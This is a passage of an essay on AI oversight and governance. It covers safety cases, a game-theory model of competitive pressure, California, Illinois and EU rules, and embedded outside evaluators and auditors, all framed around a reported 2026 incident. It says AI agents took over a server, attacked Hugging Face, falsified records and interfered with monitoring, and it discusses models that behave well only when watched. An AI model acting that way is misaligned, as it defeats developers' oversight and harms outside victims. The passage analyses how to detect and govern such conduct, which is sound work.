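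The same lawsuit claims that OpenAI had made 27 losses of control public, after telling investigators about more than 80. Many of these may have been minor, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. But if the figures are right, the public knows about only a third of the cases, and those may not be typical. Counting causes from the famous incidents could therefore overweight factors that make an incident hard to keep private, such as an outside victim.

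OpenAI had required Astra to pass an alignment test before wider use inside the company, and in September it promised to slow or stop development when continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. Under that promise, someone still has to recognise the danger and persuade others to stop. If a safety case were required before training could continue, the people who wanted to go on would have to show that the risk was acceptable.

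*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments for deploying a system. The Hugging Face attack happened before deployment, so a safety case would have had to come much earlier to prevent it. On 7 July, for example, the people restarting ExploitGym would have had to explain why agents that had just taken over a server would not do it again. "We have fixed the server" would have been a weak answer, and an independent reviewer might have asked about the message board.

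The argument would also need evidence that the safeguards work when agents try to defeat them. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to interfere with its monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A safety case that relied on a monitor would have to show that the agents could not turn it off. That would take technical research and a manager willing to wait for the result.

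## Audits, laws and outside evaluators

No American law required OpenAI to produce a safety case before it restarted ExploitGym in July 2026. If safety depends on institutions, it also depends on those outside the company. A legislature, an auditor or a government laboratory can change what a developer gains or loses by being careful. Their effect depends partly on what the developer's rivals are doing.

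### How competition can defeat a careful company

Suppose two companies can each develop their next model carefully or in a hurry. The invented numbers below stand for how well each company does, counting profits and accidents.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

In what game theorists call an assurance game, two companies both prefer mutual care, but mistrust alone can lead them both to hurry. Each does better by being careful if it expects the other to be careful. If it expects the other to hurry, it hurries too, because its rival would otherwise take its customers and might cause an accident anyway.

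If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 4*p* to A and hurrying is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Care is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A company with an excellent safety culture could drop its precautions because it doubts that its rival will be careful, much as Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause to cases where it was well ahead. This becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows. If A has five rivals and each is independently 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all five will be careful is only about 59%.

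Outsiders can help by giving A evidence about B, which raises *p* if B is careful. They can also impose a penalty *f* on hurrying, which lowers the confidence A needs to choose care to (2 − *f*)/3. A penalty of half a point lowers it from 67% to 50%, and a penalty above 2 makes care the better choice whatever B does.

Evidence is enough only if the payoffs are like these. If a company got 5 instead of 3 for hurrying alone, it would gain by hurrying even if it fully trusted its rival not to hurry, and only a penalty could change its mind.

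### What developers must do now

| | Who must comply | What they must show | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January |
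| Illinois's SB 315 | The same | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most powerful models, if they sign | Who is responsible for each risk, with what resources, and how the company keeps up a healthy risk culture | None under the code, but large fines under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August |
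| Government testing institutes | Companies that agree to tests | Whatever the tests reveal | None | Active, without the power to regulate |

### California: disclosure and protection for staff

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets each large developer write its own safety framework. The developer must explain how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It must then follow the framework and may not make misleading statements about doing so. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Some companies may also respond by promising less from the start.

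The fine is small. Even the smallest company subject to the extra duties, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million in less than a day. Delaying a launch to comply could easily cost more than the fine, so the prospect of a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general is probably a better reason to obey the law.

It is also unclear which incidents a company has to report. The definition includes loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, as well as catastrophic harm. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither, as far as anyone has reported. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did falsify some records, but lawyers could dispute whether the other conditions were met.

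California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and Illinois will give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has happened. OpenAI's staff knew by about 5 July that agents had taken over a server. If the takeover had counted as an incident, the Illinois deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and the California deadline on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Neither law lets officials halt a test, but to meet the shorter deadline OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened while there was still time to act.

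Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with giving employees a secure reporting channel and requiring companies to tell them their rights. A developer may not punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This reduces the harm employees face for speaking up, which was *K* in Diekmann's model of engineers who notice a fault.

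Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. This makes it harder for a single manager to keep an engineer's objection from the board, as Kim says one did at xAI before the law took effect.

The new protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. These employees are easy to identify in a company with a safety team, but where safety is everyone's job, an ordinary engineer cannot be sure she is one of them. California's general whistleblower law may still protect her. Outside evaluators are also missing from the list of people staff may safely tell, so the law does not clearly protect conversations like Korbak's with METR.

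### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois borrowed heavily from California and New York, then became the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house.

Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must have access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and can limit note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

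The auditor has to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have been given power. An auditor could check whether safety staff have authority by tracing what happened to ten objections they made during the year. If OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team had been part of an audited framework, an auditor could have compared the amount promised with the amount delivered.

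But the audit covers compliance with the law, and the law lets developers set many of their own standards. If xAI's model only just met the company's lax limit on dishonesty, an honest auditor would still have to report that xAI had followed its framework.

### Europe: who is responsible for what

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers how a company should organise itself in more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is up to €600 million, compared with California's $1 million.

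The code's safety chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company can meet this requirement by giving oversight to a board committee, ownership to the executives who run research and products, support and monitoring to an executive who runs neither, and assurance to an internal or external auditor who checks the whole arrangement. The company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

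This arrangement combines both disputed designs. Research managers cannot treat safety as another department's problem, and someone who does not have to deliver the product monitors how they handle it. Mia Glaese could own the risks of OpenAI's research, but another executive would have to monitor those risks.

The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture. For example, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys find that employees feel able to raise concerns. These signs are reasonable to look for, but the rules on responsibility are probably easier to enforce, because a regulator can ask who is responsible and check what else that person is in charge of.

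### Government laboratories

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the testing bodies that Britain, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024. All three were technical institutions without regulatory powers. The British institute received around £100 million until 2030 and hired dozens of researchers, while the American one started with $10 million and about a dozen staff.

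A company that submits to tests gets free expertise and can tell customers that a government has examined its model. It also risks an embarrassing result, like the British institute's report on Claude Mythos 5. A company that can withdraw its cooperation has some influence over the testers. Araujo and colleagues note the criticism that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality.

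### Whether the state laws will survive

The three state laws, including New York's, have nearly identical definitions and requirements, except that Illinois also requires an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard. That makes sense for a company worried about its rivals, since being careful is less of a disadvantage when the rules bind everyone.

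Congress could still override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of the bill's two sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand, but had not released the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the further problem of who would decide whether a state's law was more protective.

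A Utah legislator objected to a federal proposal's three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Neither he nor his fellow panelists, an industry representative and a privacy advocate, predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Illinois has prepared for such a law by accepting compliance with federal rules in place of its own, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

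### Promises made in September

In July 2026 employees of AI companies raised the question of the speed of AI development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies with access much like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

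On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as a voluntary, nonbinding pledge to set up internal oversight teams, use external auditors, and have a board committee review the reports from both. Since the accord has no penalty, it can improve how companies compete only by making them trust each other more. Signing does little to build that trust, because a company that planned to rush could sign too. Letting critics read internal records is more convincing, because a careless company has more to lose from it than a careful one.

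Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for putting evaluators inside companies. Testing a finished model just before release misses harm during training and internal use, when the attack on Hugging Face happened. It also misses risks that depend on a company's procedures and norms, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to alerts. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because its business is evaluating models, but the summer's incidents support it.

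### What the companies have carried out

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they examine. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six-person team has company hardware and office space.

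Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

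OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and did not mention the pledge. The terms for two of the evaluators differ in ways that matter:

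| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
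| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

The rule on conversations could matter a great deal. Apollo can learn from records whether a model tried to hide its reasoning, but only an employee may be able to tell it that a manager told people to ignore the problem. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That is better than saying nothing, though readers may not be able to guess what is missing.

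METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within OpenAI's terms. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work.

Six people may also be too few. A cybersecurity executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and adds that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. By Glass.ai's disputed estimate, Anthropic had about 20 full-time safety staff for each METR visitor. A small team can still be useful if it chooses what to look at and the company cannot predict the choice. These evaluators are independent, but none of them can stop a release.

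### Auditors whom the company pays

In Illinois the developer chooses its auditor and pays it. The ban on tying the fee to the result removes the most direct pressure on the auditor, but an auditor who finds serious faults may still lose the contract the next year. Keith reports that Utah's legislators are also considering how to deal with this conflict of interest.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much random assignment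 would achieve on its own, but a state could copy all of them. The nuclear industry partly avoids this conflict of interest by sending inspectors from its own institute.

The Gujarat remedy worked partly because a second person could measure the same chimney. AI auditors seldom have anything so definite to check, and may instead check whether the company has the right documents. Microsoft's figure for completed security training has the same weakness. On the panel that Keith covered, the industry representative said lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure, and suggested using established standards bodies. Industry groups have reasons to want a slow start, but he was right that somebody has to define what an audit measures. A standards body can do so only once researchers have a test that works.

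How much an independent auditor can tell the public depends on the quality of its tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would secretly work against its developer, and an honest model always passes the test. If the test catches a dishonest model half the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 2.6%. If it catches one nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5%. A more independent auditor running the weaker test would still leave the chance at about 2.6%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's policy chief made a similar point, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

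Wasil and colleagues propose a way to check such tests before anyone relies on them. Researchers would train one model to follow instructions and another to follow them only while someone is paying attention, then show an examiner only cases in which both give the same answers. The examiner would have to use the models' internal workings to tell them apart. A harder version would use a hundred models, an unknown number of them deceptive. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which research into models' internal workings had meaningfully strengthened an argument that a system was safe.

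Most of the people working on such methods, including those at METR and Apollo, come from the safety field, and the British institute hired some of the field's leading researchers. Auditing would be difficult without the field, but auditors who come from it may share the blind spots of the safety staff they examine. Legislators who want independent auditors will have to consider the auditors' professional backgrounds as well as who pays them.
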